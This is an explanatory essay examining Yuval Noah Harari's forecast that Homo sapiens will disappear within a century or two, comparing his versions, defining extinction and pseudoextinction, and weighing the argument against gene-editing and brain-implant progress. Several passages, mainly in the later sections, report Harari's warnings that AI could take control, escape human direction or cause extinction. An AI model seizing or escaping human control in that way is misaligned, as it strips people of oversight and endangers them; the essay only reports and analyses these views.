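# Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that Homo sapiens will disappear within a century or two

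## What Harari said, and when

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who writes best-selling books about the whole span of human history. Since the 2010s he has said in print and in talks that Homo sapiens will probably disappear within a century or two. He mostly meant that people would use biotechnology and artificial intelligence to turn themselves into a different kind of being, not that machines would kill everyone. His word for this is "upgrade," by which he means using technology to change human bodies and minds beyond healing the sick.

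Harari has made the prediction in print, on the radio and in several lectures. The date, his degree of confidence and even the cause vary between versions, and people who quote him usually know only one.

Harari trained as a historian. He told the Santa Barbara Independent in 2017 that academic life had pushed him towards ever narrower questions, so he specialised in medieval military history and kept the big questions as a hobby. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* persuaded him that a scholar could tackle those big questions scientifically, and once he had tenure he wrote *Sapiens* (Hebrew 2011, English 2014) and *Homo Deus* (Hebrew 2015, English 2016). He also told the paper that he had rewritten both books in English rather than translating them, and that the English *Homo Deus* was "really a different book". The English edition is therefore evidence of what he thought in 2016, but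 not necessarily of what he wrote in the 2015 Hebrew edition.

### From *Sapiens* to *Homo Deus*

The earliest version of the prediction, in *Sapiens* (Harari, 2014), is also the loosest. The book begins with a survey of extinct human species, including Homo erectus, which survived in Asia for close to 2 million years. Harari doubts that our own species "will still be around a thousand years from now", but he says this in passing, about how long species last, and gives no cause. A little earlier, though, he warns that people may soon have to contend again with "non-sapiens humans", and he refers the reader to the last chapter for the reason.

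Harari called that chapter "The End of Homo Sapiens". *An Evolutionary Singularity*, a review on the blog of the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity, summarizes it fairly fully. In this summary, Harari says that human design could replace natural selection through biological engineering, cyborg engineering (joining bodies to machines) or the engineering of inorganic life. He adds that people may soon be able to engineer their own desires, which leaves them with the question "What do we want to want?" According to the reviewer, he expects Homo sapiens to go extinct in the next hundred years or so, by human choice. But the hundred years appear only in the reviewer's own sentences, and the one passage quoted from the chapter has no date, so the review is weak evidence that Harari had settled on a century when he wrote the book.

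In a 2020 *New Yorker* profile, reposted by the Canadian Friends of the Hebrew University, Ian Parker called the ending of *Sapiens* a "cliffhanger" and wrote that Harari had spent the years since in conversations about it.

In one restatement, the disappearance could come much sooner than in the book. In *History began when humans invented gods*, a post promoting his online course on Coursera, Harari listed some of the course's more provocative conclusions. One was that Sapiens "will soon disappear", because they will upgrade themselves into completely different beings "within a few centuries or even decades". The post is dated 10 August without a year, so its place in the sequence is uncertain. It is advertising copy, and its range is so wide that it barely counts as a date, extending both earlier and later than anything in the later talks.

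By contrast, Harari was careful in *Yuval Harari on how mankind is about to control evolution* (Philps, 2015), an interview published on 25 September 2015 in The World Today, the magazine of the London policy institute Chatham House. Alan Philps asked him why a medieval military historian had taken on the whole species. Harari replied that science was opening the way to "evolution by intelligent design", meaning design by humans, and to non-organic life. Together these "could be the greatest revolution in the history of life", and he said it was up to us to make the best use of the opportunity. He described what people may become able to do, but gave no date and did not predict that humans would disappear.

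Harari returned to the disappearance of Homo sapiens in August 2016, when he told the Today programme on BBC Radio 4, "We are probably one of the last generations of Homo sapiens." The animation studio Cognitive used the line to introduce *The Future of Humanity*, its short film for the station about whether humans will use intelligent design to make an inorganic version of themselves. The phrase "one of the last generations" doesn't give a specific date. At 25 years to a generation, a century or two is four to eight generations, so the phrase fits what he said later, but it would fit an ending in fifty years equally well.

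A few weeks later, Harari opened a world tour for *Homo Deus* in London. Richard Smith, a former editor of The BMJ, attended, and his article *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* (Smith, 2016) reported a version of the prediction with a different cause. Harari spoke of re-engineering brains and bodies, but in Smith's account the possible "end of humanity" would come because artificial intelligence would create something much more powerful than humans. Machines were more likely to push people aside than to destroy them. Harari also described, "as a distant possibility", a superclass that controls the technology and a useless class that nobody needs, and he thought the two might evolve into different species. Someone in the audience could have come away with a rather different forecast from the one in *Sapiens*, although Smith was condensing a 90-minute event into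 a short article, so the emphasis on AI may owe something to his summary.

Harari makes the claim conditional in *Homo Deus*, writing that "once technology enables us to re-engineer human minds, Homo sapiens will disappear". He expects history to end then too, and to be followed by something that people like us cannot comprehend. The news site Quartz reprinted the passage around the time of the American edition.

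In this sentence, Harari claims that Homo sapiens will disappear if people gain the power to re-engineer minds, but he dates neither event. He states the link between them without hedging, but a few lines later he says only that people similar to us "are likely" to use biotechnology on their own minds. A reader who accepts all of this has a reason to expect the disappearance at some point, but cannot tell whether to expect it in 2100 or 2900. In the same paragraph, Harari calls attempts to predict the world of 2100 or 2200 "a waste of time".

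### The talks of 2017 and 2018

Harari added the time frame in his lectures. On 22 February 2017 he spoke at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. (The Council's page gives the date as 27 February, the day of a different lecture in California, but the listing for the television broadcast, CUNY TV's *Homo Deus* (2017), gives the taping date as the 22nd.) In the transcript, Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he says it is "very likely that within a century or two" Homo sapiens will disappear. This is the fullest and least ambiguous version he gave in these years. He says we will disappear because "we will use technology to upgrade ourselves", not because robots will kill us as in a Hollywood film. He expects the result to differ from us far more than we differ from Neanderthals, the extinct human species of Europe and western Asia.

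People tend to overlook two qualifications in that sentence. Harari says that Homo sapiens "as we have known it for thousands of years" will disappear, and that we, "or at least some of us", will upgrade ourselves. Later in the talk, he worries that upgrading only some people could split humankind into biological castes, with a gap between them that is almost impossible to close.

His confidence about the technology varied within the same talk. He said flatly that the main products of the 21st-century economy "will be bodies, brains, and minds". A few minutes later he said, more cautiously, that in the coming century humankind "may have the ability" to replace natural selection and "may gain the ability" to create inorganic life. These hedged claims are consistent with his forecast, since something that may happen in one century can be very likely over two.

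Five days later, on 27 February, he gave a free public lecture at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and this time he began with the forecast. He said that Homo sapiens did not have much of a future left, that we were probably one of the last generations, and that humans like us would disappear "in a century or two at most, I guess". He said the "beings or entities" that would then dominate the earth would differ from us more than we differ from Neanderthals or chimpanzees.

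Those words come from a third-party transcript, The Singju Post's *Homo Deus*, which there is decent reason to trust. Dankner's student newspaper report on the lecture, *Yuval Noah Harari Warns UCSB Algorithms are Taking Over*, names the hall and Jonathan Schooler, the psychology professor who introduced Harari. Its longer quotations match the transcript almost word for word. A video page, Science and Nonduality's *Homo Deus*, gives the same recording date and much the same description. But Dankner doesn't quote the forecast itself, so only the transcript supports the exact wording of the opening.

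In New York, Harari had said that people would upgrade themselves out of existence, but in Santa Barbara he did not explain how they would disappear. He moved straight on to the subject of his lecture, the shift of authority from human feelings to algorithms that know people better than they know themselves, which he called a sign of the coming revolution. Someone who heard only this lecture could reasonably have concluded that the new rulers of the earth would be software.

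The shortest version of the prediction is the headline of an interview published on 19 March 2017 in the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper: "Homo sapiens as we know them will disappear in a century or so". Editors usually write headlines, so the unqualified "will" may not be Harari's. The headline also shortens the timescale, since he had allowed up to two centuries in New York.

On 24 January 2018, Harari presented the forecast at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. The official session page, World Economic Forum's *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018), lists him with Gillian Tett. Danaylov (2018), in *Yuval Harari at the World Economic Forum*, noted that he spoke on the main stage after Angela Merkel and before Emmanuel Macron. A published summary, getAbstract's *Will the Future Be Human?*, reports him as saying that today's humans may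 be among the last Homo sapiens, and that within one or two centuries entities as different from us as we are from chimpanzees will reign. The summary is a paraphrase, and it wrongly calls chimpanzees our ancestors. In the first chapter of *Sapiens*, Harari describes them as cousins who share an ancestor with us. By this point his emphasis had shifted again, to data. He argued that whoever controls the data will decide what the future entities look like.

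### The versions side by side

| Occasion | Time span | Confidence | Cause of the change | Species for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sapiens*, first chapter (2011; English 2014) | Within a thousand years | "Doubtful" that the species lasts longer | None given at that point | Homo erectus, for how long it survived |
| *Sapiens*, last chapter, in a reviewer's account | About a century (reviewer's figure) | Flat prediction (reviewer's wording) | Human choice, through engineered life | None |
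| Coursera post (10 August, no year) | "A few centuries or even decades" | "Will" | Upgrade | None |
| Chatham House interview, opening answer (September 2015) | None | "Could be" a revolution; no disappearance | Human design and non-organic life | None |
| BBC radio (August 2016) | "One of the last generations" | "Probably" | None in the quoted line | None |
| London talk, in Smith's report (September 2016) | None | "Could be" | AI more powerful than humans | None |
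| *Homo Deus* (English 2016) | None | "Will", once a condition holds | Re-engineering of human minds | Homo erectus |
| New York talk (22 February 2017) | "Within a century or two" | "Very likely" | Upgrade of "at least some of us" | Neanderthals |
| Santa Barbara talk (27 February 2017) | "A century or two at most" | "Probably", "I guess" | None in the forecast itself | Neanderthals, chimpanzees |
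| Observer headline (19 March 2017) | "A century or so" | "Will" | None | None |
| Davos talk, in a summary (24 January 2018) | One or two centuries | "May be" | Engineering of bodies, brains and minds | Chimpanzees |

The two time spans are consistent, since anyone who expects the species to be gone in two hundred years will also doubt that it has a thousand. But the later claim, made in New York, is much stronger than the one in *Homo Deus*. It depends on the extra premise that people will gain the power to re-engineer minds, and use it widely enough to matter, before about 2200. Harari takes this premise for granted in the talks but does not assert it in the passage from the book.

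I would not read much into the movement between "very likely" and "I guess".

Harari was speaking to two different audiences, five days apart, and he gave no numerical probability in any of these versions. "Probably" is a fair middle reading of how likely he thinks the disappearance is.

The choice of species matters more, because it is Harari's only measure of how large the change will be. In *Homo Deus* he argues that small changes in genes, hormones and neurons turned Homo erectus, who made flint knives, into a species that makes spaceships, and that a few more changes might open a similar gap between us and our engineered descendants. In New York he said our successors would differ from us "far more" than we differ from Neanderthals. In Santa Barbara he added chimpanzees, whose line split from ours about 6 million years ago by his own account in *Sapiens*. In about six months he had gone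 from saying that our successors might differ from us as much as we differ from an earlier human to saying that they will differ from us more than we differ from an ape. He didn't explain in either talk why the gap had grown.

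## What "disappear" means

Harari said in his Carnegie Council talk that people will upgrade themselves out of existence, which rules out extermination by killer robots but leaves open what would count as Homo sapiens being gone. If only "some of us" upgrade, as he allowed, the rest will still be here. Whether Homo sapiens has disappeared depends on which technology people use, and on whether a species is a breeding population or a kind of mind.

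### The three routes

In *Homo Deus*, Harari describes three ways humans might upgrade themselves into gods: biological engineering, cyborg engineering and the engineering of non-organic beings. He has something like the Greek gods in mind, since he imagines people buying the strength of Hercules or the wisdom of Athena.

Biological engineering would keep the body organic but rewrite our genetic code, rewire the brain, alter the body's chemistry and perhaps grow new limbs. These changes would not all affect the species in the same way, though Harari groups them together. Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, passes the change to later generations, while rewiring an adult's brain changes only that person. Harari expects upgrades to come from ordinary medicine. In MPR News' *Are cyborgs in our future?*, an interview with the NPR presenter Ari Shapiro, he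 said that methods for repairing memory damaged by Alzheimer's disease would very likely work on healthy people's memories too.

Cyborg engineering joins the body to devices such as bionic hands, artificial eyes or tiny robots that travel in the blood and repair damage. A cyborg's parts need not all be in one place. Harari points out that an elephant with its brain in India and its feet in Australia is dead, but a cyborg surgeon in Stockholm could operate in Tokyo, in Chicago and on Mars through remote eyes and hands. The existing examples he gives are more modest. Monkeys had moved detached bionic limbs through electrodes in their brains, and several hundred workers at a Stockholm technology hub had chips in their hands that opened doors. The surgeon would need a brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain with a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to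 it. Her organic brain would stay in charge, and her genes would not change, so her children would not inherit the extra eyes and hands.

The engineering of non-organic beings replaces even the organic brain with software. On a16z, the podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Harari mentioned talk of uploading consciousness into computers and of creating it there. An uploaded mind would start from a particular person, although philosophers dispute whether the copy would be that person. A mind created from scratch would not come from any person, so building one would not upgrade a human.

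So "upgrade" is the wrong word for this route, though Harari lists it as a way of upgrading humans. He was more careful in *Yuval Harari*, where he told the journalist Ezra Klein that we would either upgrade ourselves into a totally different kind of being or create such a being, which would then take over. His later description of AI as "an alien agent", in the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, also fits a being with no human ancestors.

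### Dying out and turning into something else

A species can end in two ways. Its members can die and leave no descendants, which is extinction by death, or its descendants can live on but change so much that they belong to a different species, which is pseudoextinction.

The tyrannosaur Daspletosaurus is a probable case of pseudoextinction. *A transitional species of Daspletosaurus Russell, 1970 from the Judith River Formation* presents evidence that one species of this dinosaur evolved into the next. The intermediate species, D. wilsoni, has only one feature that both of its relatives, D. torosus and D. horneri, lack. This suggests it was an ancestor, because a side branch would probably have more unique features. If this is right, the D. wilsoni line did not die out, and palaeontologists give its later members another name.

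*A new, transitional centrosaurine ceratopsid from the Upper Cretaceous Two Medicine Formation*, a study of horned dinosaurs, explains how new fossils could refute a story like this. If the supposed ancestor and descendant turn up in rocks of the same age, the line split, and the older form did not simply turn into the newer one. The same test works for Harari's forecast. As long as unmodified people live alongside upgraded ones, the human line has at most split, and Homo sapiens has not disappeared.

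Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates*, put the distinction into a formula. In their model, a species can produce an offshoot and carry on, split into two new species and vanish, turn into one new species, or die out without descendants. Species then vanish from the fossil record at the rate

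μ* = λβ + λₐ + μ

Here λ is the rate at which lineages branch, β is the probability that the parent species vanishes when they do, λₐ is the rate at which species evolve into successors without branching, and μ is the rate at which species die out without descendants. Only μ is a rate at which lineages end, so if it is zero, species can still vanish from the record even though every lineage survives.

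The team compared fossils with family trees of living species for nine groups of organisms. The two gave matching rates for only three groups under a standard model, but were compatible for eight under the new one. The new model includes the standard one as a special case, so it had to do at least as well, but it could still have failed on more than one group. The result suggests that much of the mismatch came from counting transformations as extinctions.

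Biological engineering could therefore end Homo sapiens by pseudoextinction if heritable changes reached every family line. Cyborg engineering could also leave changed descendants, but only if each generation fitted its children with the devices. Building non-organic beings would not by itself end Homo sapiens. People would also have to die out, perhaps because they stopped having children, and that would be extinction by death even if nobody killed them.

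Torres (2025) notes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that most people take human extinction to mean that Homo sapiens vanishes entirely and forever. Many futurists also count our successors as human, even non-biological ones, so for them the species could vanish without human extinction. Two people who both say they oppose human extinction may therefore want opposite futures. Harari is predicting human extinction in the ordinary sense, but by the futurists' definition he is mostly predicting that humanity will continue in another form.

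Some of these futurists also require successors to have a moral status comparable to ours. This matters for the non-organic route because Harari told Klein that computers might become superintelligent without being conscious. If moral status depends on being able to feel, such machines would not meet the requirement, and a world containing only them would be a case of human extinction on either definition.

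Torres also distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Pseudoextinction could be gentle, with each generation having children and dying at the usual age, and still end in a world without Homo sapiens.

### Three claims that Harari runs together

Harari's wordings contain three claims that could come true separately:

- No unmodified humans remain.
- Humans remain, but other beings dominate.
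- Human minds have changed so much that the old name no longer fits.

In his Santa Barbara lecture, Harari predicted in a single sentence that humans would disappear and that other beings would dominate. The second claim is much weaker, since humans could lose control of the planet without vanishing from it, and he seems to have been surer of it. When Klein asked whether humans would be the dominant actor on earth in 200 or 300 years, he answered "Absolutely not" and called the question very easy. He qualified his answer with "if we exist at all", which leaves open whether the species will survive.

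In *Homo Deus*, Harari predicts that Homo sapiens will disappear once technology can re-engineer human minds. He argues that we can still find ourselves in Confucius and Sophocles because the deep structures of the mind have not changed since they wrote. This suggests a rough criterion, that Homo sapiens is gone when our descendants can no longer recognise themselves in Oedipus or Hamlet. Harari does not say how much change would be enough. In *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), he imagined governments, companies and armies enhancing intelligence and discipline while neglecting compassion, artistic sensitivity and spirituality. He called the result "a race of humans", although their minds would be very unlike ours.

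In the same speech, Harari also used "disappear" to mean extinction by death rather than upgrading. He said that if countries return to constant war with this century's technologies, our species will probably annihilate itself, and that even if we disappear, something will survive us, perhaps the rats.

### Breeding or minds

The most familiar biological definition of a species is a population whose members can have fertile offspring with one another. On this definition, cyborg engineering could not end Homo sapiens by itself, because implants do not alter eggs or sperm. Genetic engineering could, if it left modified people unable to have children with unmodified people. But it could do so without changing how people think and feel, and the new species would then still be moved by *Hamlet*.

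If minds are what matter, as Harari suggests, a brain implant could end Homo sapiens within a generation without changing any genes, and the emergence of a new species that thought and felt as we do would hardly count as a disappearance.

Biologists don't apply the breeding test strictly either. Neanderthals and Homo sapiens had children together, and many specialists still class them as separate species. Nobody can test whether fossils would have interbred, so palaeontologists mostly go by physical form. *Body-size evolution in gastropods across the Plio-Pleistocene extinction in the western Atlantic* puts the average length of the sea snail Torcula exoleta at about 48 millimetres, half that of the older species from which it probably descends.

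Simborg complains in *How the human species has evolved* that *Homo Deus* and similar books never address exactly when and how a new species would arise from ours. The complaint is fair if "species" has its biological meaning. Harari's comparisons with Neanderthals and chimpanzees sound biological, but his argument is mostly about minds.

### Four cases

Four imagined futures show how far apart these meanings are.

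| Future | No unmodified humans remain | Other beings dominate | Minds too different for the old name | Homo sapiens survives as a breeding population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upgraded elite beside an unmodified majority | No | Probably | Perhaps, for the elite | Yes |
| Everyone edited against disease only | Yes, literally | No | No | Yes |
| Everyone uses brain implants but could have children with the unmodified | Yes, apart from newborns | No | Depends on the implants | Yes |
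| AI in charge, humans unchanged | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Homo sapiens survives as a breeding population in all four.

Harari has often described a future with an upgraded elite. In an essay republished as Madan's *We can witness the most unequal societies in history*, he argues that aristocrats used to imagine they were naturally superior, and that biotechnology could make this true of the rich by 2100, creating the "biological castes" of his New York talk. States in the 20th century paid for mass education and health care because they needed soldiers and workers, he argues, but once AI does that work, elites may prefer to upgrade a few million rich people. In a crisis, he adds, they would be tempted to abandon everyone else. *Uploading inequality* (Steyn, 2021) reports that he was still warning of "real biological inequality" on *60 Minutes* in 2021.

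The caste idea is hard to reconcile with the forecast. Homo sapiens disappears by upgrading only if nearly everyone upgrades, and the castes would not last if most people could do that. Harari told MPR News that upgrades would go to a small elite "at least at first", so perhaps he expected them to spread later. But they could hardly spread to everyone if the gap is as hard to close as he says.

There are two obvious ways for the unmodified majority to disappear after all. They might choose to join the upgraded, which is how the ACM Ubiquity reviewer thinks the story ends. Or they might die out, and Torres thinks that Homo sapiens would probably not survive in a world run by its successors. That would be an upgrade for a few people and extinction by death for most, which is much grimmer than what Harari described in New York. He probably wasn't relying on castes for his forecast, though. In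 the Carnegie Council discussion he called a world of castes "just a possibility", while he had called the disappearance very likely. (He also ended the talk by saying that what he had outlined were not forecasts, which is difficult to square with "very likely".)

"Disappear" must mean more than "no unmodified humans remain". If all parents removed a few inherited illnesses from their embryos, everyone would strictly be modified, but nobody would say that the species had vanished. Harari also excludes healing the sick from what he calls an "upgrade". That distinction might be hard to maintain in practice, since by his own argument a treatment that protects memory could also improve it.

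If everyone had a brain implant, Homo sapiens would still exist by the breeding criterion, because every baby would be born an ordinary Homo sapiens. If people stopped making implants, the next generation would grow up much like us. Whether the adults still counted as Homo sapiens by the criterion of minds would depend on what the implants did. An implant that only stored telephone numbers would change very little. The reviewer also mentions networks of directly connected humans, and people who had lived in one since childhood might find *Hamlet* incomprehensible.

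If AI took control but left people as they are, Harari would have been right when he told Klein that we would not dominate the earth, but Homo sapiens would not have disappeared. Harari raised this possibility in New York too. He said humans would very likely stay in control in the short term, but algorithms might later become too sophisticated for anyone to understand, and authority would then pass to them even from the elite. Loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems, has become more prominent in his later warnings. In one of them, Fortune (2023) reported, he called AI an "alien species" that could cause human extinction.

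## Does the argument support the date?

Harari has never set out the forecast as a formal argument, but his books and talks supply most of the steps. To conclude that Homo sapiens will probably disappear within a century or two, he needs five things to be true:

1. Technology will become able to re-engineer human minds.
2. People will use it to do so.
3. The results will differ from us more than we differ from Neanderthals.
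4. The change will reach everyone, or at least whoever dominates the planet.
5. All this will take no more than a century or two.

"Very likely" is hard to justify for an argument with this many premises. If it means 90 per cent, and each premise is equally likely given the ones before it, each would have to be about 98 per cent likely. If each were 80 per cent likely, which is generous for claims about the 22nd century, the forecast would have about a one in three chance of coming true. Harari's three routes improve the odds somewhat, since only one of them has to work.

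### Re-engineering minds

Work on heritable genome editing is still aimed at disease. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that is using cells to test its technology for repairing defective genes. The company hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. In 2021 the science writer Natalie de Souza guessed that editing out single-gene diseases would be safe and predictable enough "in ten years or so". A cell biologist quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Slew of new books accept the baseless premise* (2021) thought there was no basis for assuming it could be done safely at all. Five years later, companies are still trying to establish whether it can.

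Even completely successful repair of a defective gene would provide little evidence about minds, because the child would have the version of the gene that most people already have.

Minds are also much harder to alter. Reviewing *Homo Deus* for the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Philip Kitcher contrasts well-understood genetic diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, sickle-cell disease and Huntington's, with schizophrenia, which depends on DNA at many places in the genome. He thinks Harari assumes a biological understanding of behaviour far beyond what people who know the difficulties would dream of.

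In *Sapiens*, Harari asks why genetic engineers who can create genius mice should not create genius humans. The evolutionary biologist Darshana Narayanan replies in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022) with the example of the gene for monoamine oxidase-A, an enzyme whose low activity scientists have linked to aggression. Many people with low activity are not violent, and children who have it often thrive in loving homes. Editing this one gene would therefore often fail to make people peaceful.

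This is a good objection to the idea of single genes for fidelity or genius, but it doesn't rule out reshaping minds by altering many genes at once. Breeders gave dogs very different temperaments without knowing what a gene was, but they needed many generations and could discard their failures. Harari concedes some of this. Lawrence Klepp's Washington Examiner review, *Predicting Ourselves Out of the Future*, quotes him as calling the revamping of the human mind "an extremely complex and dangerous undertaking".

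Brain-computer interfaces are further along, in that people already have them. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink's work has more than 30 participants. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the company begin a pivotal trial, the late stage that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, may be eligible. The implant's threads record neurons' activity, which software turns into computer commands. Moran (2026) reports in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* that paralysed people have also tested implants that move robotic arms or decode intended speech.

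These devices read the brain, and a person who moves a cursor by thought has the same mind as before. Re-engineering a mind would require writing to the brain. Doctors already do this crudely when they treat Parkinson's disease with electrical stimulation. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a more ambitious design, in which neurons grown outside the body would be laid on the brain's surface and grow into it. The device would then write to them with light, though a patent is not evidence that the design works in people.

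In *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship* (2018), the physicist Marcelo Gleiser argues that monitoring about 85 billion neurons and trillions of synapses, the detail Harari's vision requires, is highly implausible, and that our map of the brain will always be incomplete. He is probably right about the map, but engineers may not need a complete one. Psychiatrists, for example, prescribe drugs that change people's moods without knowing what every neuron is doing.

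Criticism of Harari has held up worst on AI. Kitcher described Harari's confidence that AI would match all human capacities as closer to "an avowal of faith" than a prediction. David Berlinski wrote in the journal Inference (2018) that a general learning algorithm was "not even in sight". By late 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and discuss both in ordinary language, so Harari's guess looks better than theirs.

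But AI bears mainly on the third route, which affects who will dominate the earth rather than whether Homo sapiens survives. AI could also hasten our disappearance indirectly by speeding up biological research. That may be the best reason to think two centuries is long enough.

Another of Berlinski's complaints, which has held up better, is that Harari treats anything as possible if the laws of physics do not forbid it, and so accepts Silicon Valley's promises too easily. The first premise is very plausible if "able" means able in principle. But the forecast depends on a technology that works reliably on living people, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

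### Whether people would use it, and how far they would go

Harari supports the second premise in *Homo Deus* by saying that our past record and present values make us "likely to reach out for bliss, divinity and immortality". John Gray, who criticises the book in the New Statesman, offers an even better argument for the premise. He thinks that if anyone managed to slow the technology down, a geopolitical or ideological rival would soon speed it up again.

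Other motives are decent. Kitcher argues that editing eggs and sperm to prevent hereditary disease would often be the compassionate choice. He also sees no obvious objection to treatments to preserve memory and hearing into old age, as long as everyone could have them.

Laws currently restrict the use of edited embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. From 2015 the US Congress used its annual spending bills to stop the FDA from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Bans like these could delay the technology for decades, but this is probably the premise most likely to hold of the five, because it's hard to believe that every country would keep a ban for two centuries.

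It is less safe if it means people will use the technology to become a different kind of being. Kitcher points out that ambitious parents want their children to be taller or cleverer than other children. Parents can want their daughter to do well in exams without wanting a daughter they can't understand.

The third premise has the same problem. Harari's point that little biology separates us from Homo erectus is a reason to think an enormous change is possible, but it doesn't make one likely, since most small changes to a working brain would presumably be useless or harmful.

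Natural selection also acted on variants over hundreds of thousands of years. Engineers who edited embryos would have to wait about 20 years to see what an adult mind was like, so two centuries would allow about ten rounds of trial and revision. Better computer models might shorten this process, but someone would still have to grow up with each design. Harari himself warned at the Carnegie Council that we know very little about the mind and might cause an "internal ecological disaster" by tampering with it. An early disaster of that kind could deter people from trying again for a long time.

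### Reaching everyone

How quickly the change could reach everyone depends on whether it comes only through births. The arithmetic here is neither Harari's nor his critics'.

Suppose that anyone born unmodified stays unmodified, and that some people live to 100. For no unmodified person to remain on a given date, every baby born in the previous hundred years must have been modified. For Homo sapiens to be gone in this sense by 2126, every baby born from today would have to be modified. About 130 million babies are born each year, almost none with edited genomes, so the one-century version of the prediction has already failed under these assumptions. For the species to be gone by 2226, every baby born from 2126 onwards would have to be modified. The world would have a century to make editing universal, including in the poorest countries and among people who object on religious grounds.

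One to two centuries is about four to seven generations, at about 28 years each, and inheritance would do little to make edited genes more common in that time. Suppose doctors edited both copies of a gene in 1 per cent of the babies in one generation and then stopped. If couples paired up at random and the edit did not affect how many children people had, about 72 per cent of people seven generations later would have an edited ancestor, but the edited version would still make up only about 1 per cent of the copies of that gene.

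The limit goes away if technology can change adults, or if "disappear" only means that other beings dominate.

| What has to happen | Within one century | Within two centuries |
|---|---|---|
| No unmodified people remain, and change comes only through births | Every birth modified from 2026 | Every birth modified from 2126 |
| No unmodified people remain, but adults can be changed too | Everyone alive modified by 2126 | Everyone alive modified by 2226 |
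| Upgraded people or machines dominate | A powerful minority, or AI, in charge by 2126 | The same by 2226 |

The last row is by far the easiest to satisfy, and it leaves Homo sapiens alive.

Harari has argued against the universal spread of upgrades that the other two rows require. In *Death Is Optional* (Harari and Kahneman, 2015), a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he said that healing the sick is egalitarian because it brings people up to a norm of health. He called upgrading an elitist project because it has no such norm, and he warned against trusting that it would trickle down. He then suggested another way the unmodified could disappear, saying that people too slow to join the revolution would "probably become extinct".

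He didn't say how they would die out. In the same conversation he guessed that there would be enough food for everyone, and that most people with nothing useful to do would get by on drugs and computer games. People living that way would still be Homo sapiens.

Gray has a different objection to this premise. He says "humanity" cannot upgrade itself because it isn't an agent that carries out projects. In his account, governments and powerful corporations would create many kinds of post-human, criminal cartels and religious cults would use any they could get hold of, and the process would drift without an endpoint. His argument makes the second premise more likely, since nobody could stop everyone else. But it also makes universal change less likely, because some people could refuse and nobody could force them.

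### Why a century or two?

The date is the least supported part of the argument. Harari doesn't derive it from a rate of progress or a survey of experts. He told Kahneman that he was neither a biologist nor a computer scientist, and was "not in a position to say" whether the ideas could be realised. How long the technology will take is a question for biologists and computer scientists, so his timescale has no basis. Gleiser noticed the same gap after the Davos talk. He thought Harari was right to be vague about when the change would come, but noted that Harari still treated the change as "pretty much a done deal".

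Specialists are not much more precise. Berlinski quotes the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who said in 2014 that neuroscience would need "decades or even hundreds of years" to understand the deep principles of the brain. That range includes Harari's century or two and extends well beyond it. The journalist Ashlee Vance, who has reported on Neuralink for eight years, writes in *The Merge* that he cannot claim to know how fast brain implants or AI will progress.

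Extrapolating from present numbers doesn't settle the date either. Neuralink, founded in 2016, had a little over 30 participants in 2026. If that number doubled every two years, it would reach 8 billion, roughly the world's population, in about 56 years. Doubling every five years would take 140 years, and doubling every ten would take 280. These rates are guesses, and they put the date before, inside and after Harari's window. Having an implant also wouldn't necessarily give a person a different mind.

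In Harari's favour, two centuries is a long time for a technology to develop. James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, only 64 years before the New York talk. *The Misguided Pessimism of "Homo Deus"* (proto.life, 2017) argues that the book underestimates what is coming.

His timescale also assumes that research will continue without a major interruption. A war that set science back by a century, for example, would delay the disappearance he predicts. Kitcher complains that in *Homo Deus* Harari mentions climate change, nuclear weapons and inequality only in passing, and doesn't seem worried that they might upset his projections.

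Together, the premises make it reasonable to think that people will some day change human minds a great deal. It's also plausible that something other than ordinary humans will be in charge within two centuries, and AI has made that more plausible since 2017. But the premises don't make it very likely that Homo sapiens will be gone by then.

### Is it a forecast at all?

Harari might reply that he was never forecasting. He told Kahneman that his work was "the opposite of predicting the future", because a forecaster narrows the range of possibilities and he wants to widen it. Near the end of the Carnegie Council talk, he described its contents as possibilities, "not forecasts". CBS News' *Yuval Noah Harari on the power of data* records that he agreed with the century-or-two line when a presenter put it to him in 2021, but said later in the interview that he was trying to warn people and not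 to "prophesy".

*Homo Deus* contains both positions. Klepp quotes Harari calling what he offers "a historical prediction, not a political manifesto". Berlinski quotes another line, in which Harari says the book's predictions are only an attempt to discuss present dilemmas and "an invitation to change the future". Kitcher wonders whether the book should have consisted of questions, since it states its theses so firmly and then turns them into questions on the last page.

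The disclaimers don't withdraw the prediction, because "very likely" is a stronger claim than "possible". Saying that an event is very likely within a century or two gives it a probability and a deadline, which a forecaster can do without knowing the future. Harari also accepted that role in the questions after the same New York session, when he said that his "skills as a forecaster" lay in long-term trends and that big things were easier to predict than small ones.

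Narayanan says Harari has a habit of good-naturedly denying that he can predict the future and then answering as if he could. One of her examples is an interview with the Canadian journalist Steve Paikin, in which Harari said humans would quite likely disappear within a hundred years.

A warning can also be a forecast, as when a doctor tells a smoker that he will probably get ill and hopes to be wrong. On the most charitable reading, Harari means that Homo sapiens will very likely disappear if we carry on as we are. This fits his remark in New York that people can still do something about the possibilities they dislike. But a conditional forecast still needs evidence for its probability, and a warning deserves less attention if what it warns of is unlikely.

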